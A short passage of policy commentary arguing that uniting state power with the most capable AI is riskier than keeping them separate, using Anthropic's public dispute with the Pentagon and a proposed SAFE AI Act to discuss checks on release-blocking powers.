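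Putting the state's powers and the best AI under one command is more dangerous than keeping them separate, at least until a company has a model so capable that it no longer needs the state's consent. A government already has an army, police and the power to tax, and advanced AI could do much of the work of the people it now relies on to exercise those powers. A company with the same model would lack the army and the police, so it would have to win over the government or defeat it.

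Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests how separate ownership works as a check. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent the two uses it objected to, but it made the disagreement public and brought it before judges. In a state-owned laboratory, the same objection might have gone into a memo that an official ignored.

Regulation usefully divides power between the company, which can build a model but may not be able to release it, and the government, which can stop the release but doesn't get to use the model. The division would weaken if the government became the company's largest customer or shareholder. It also depends on who can order a release stopped. Under the SAFE AI Act that would be the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, and a president could use the power against a company that had displeased him. The sponsors promise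 due process, but to be worth much it would have to include written reasons for each order and a quick hearing before a judge cleared to see the evidence.
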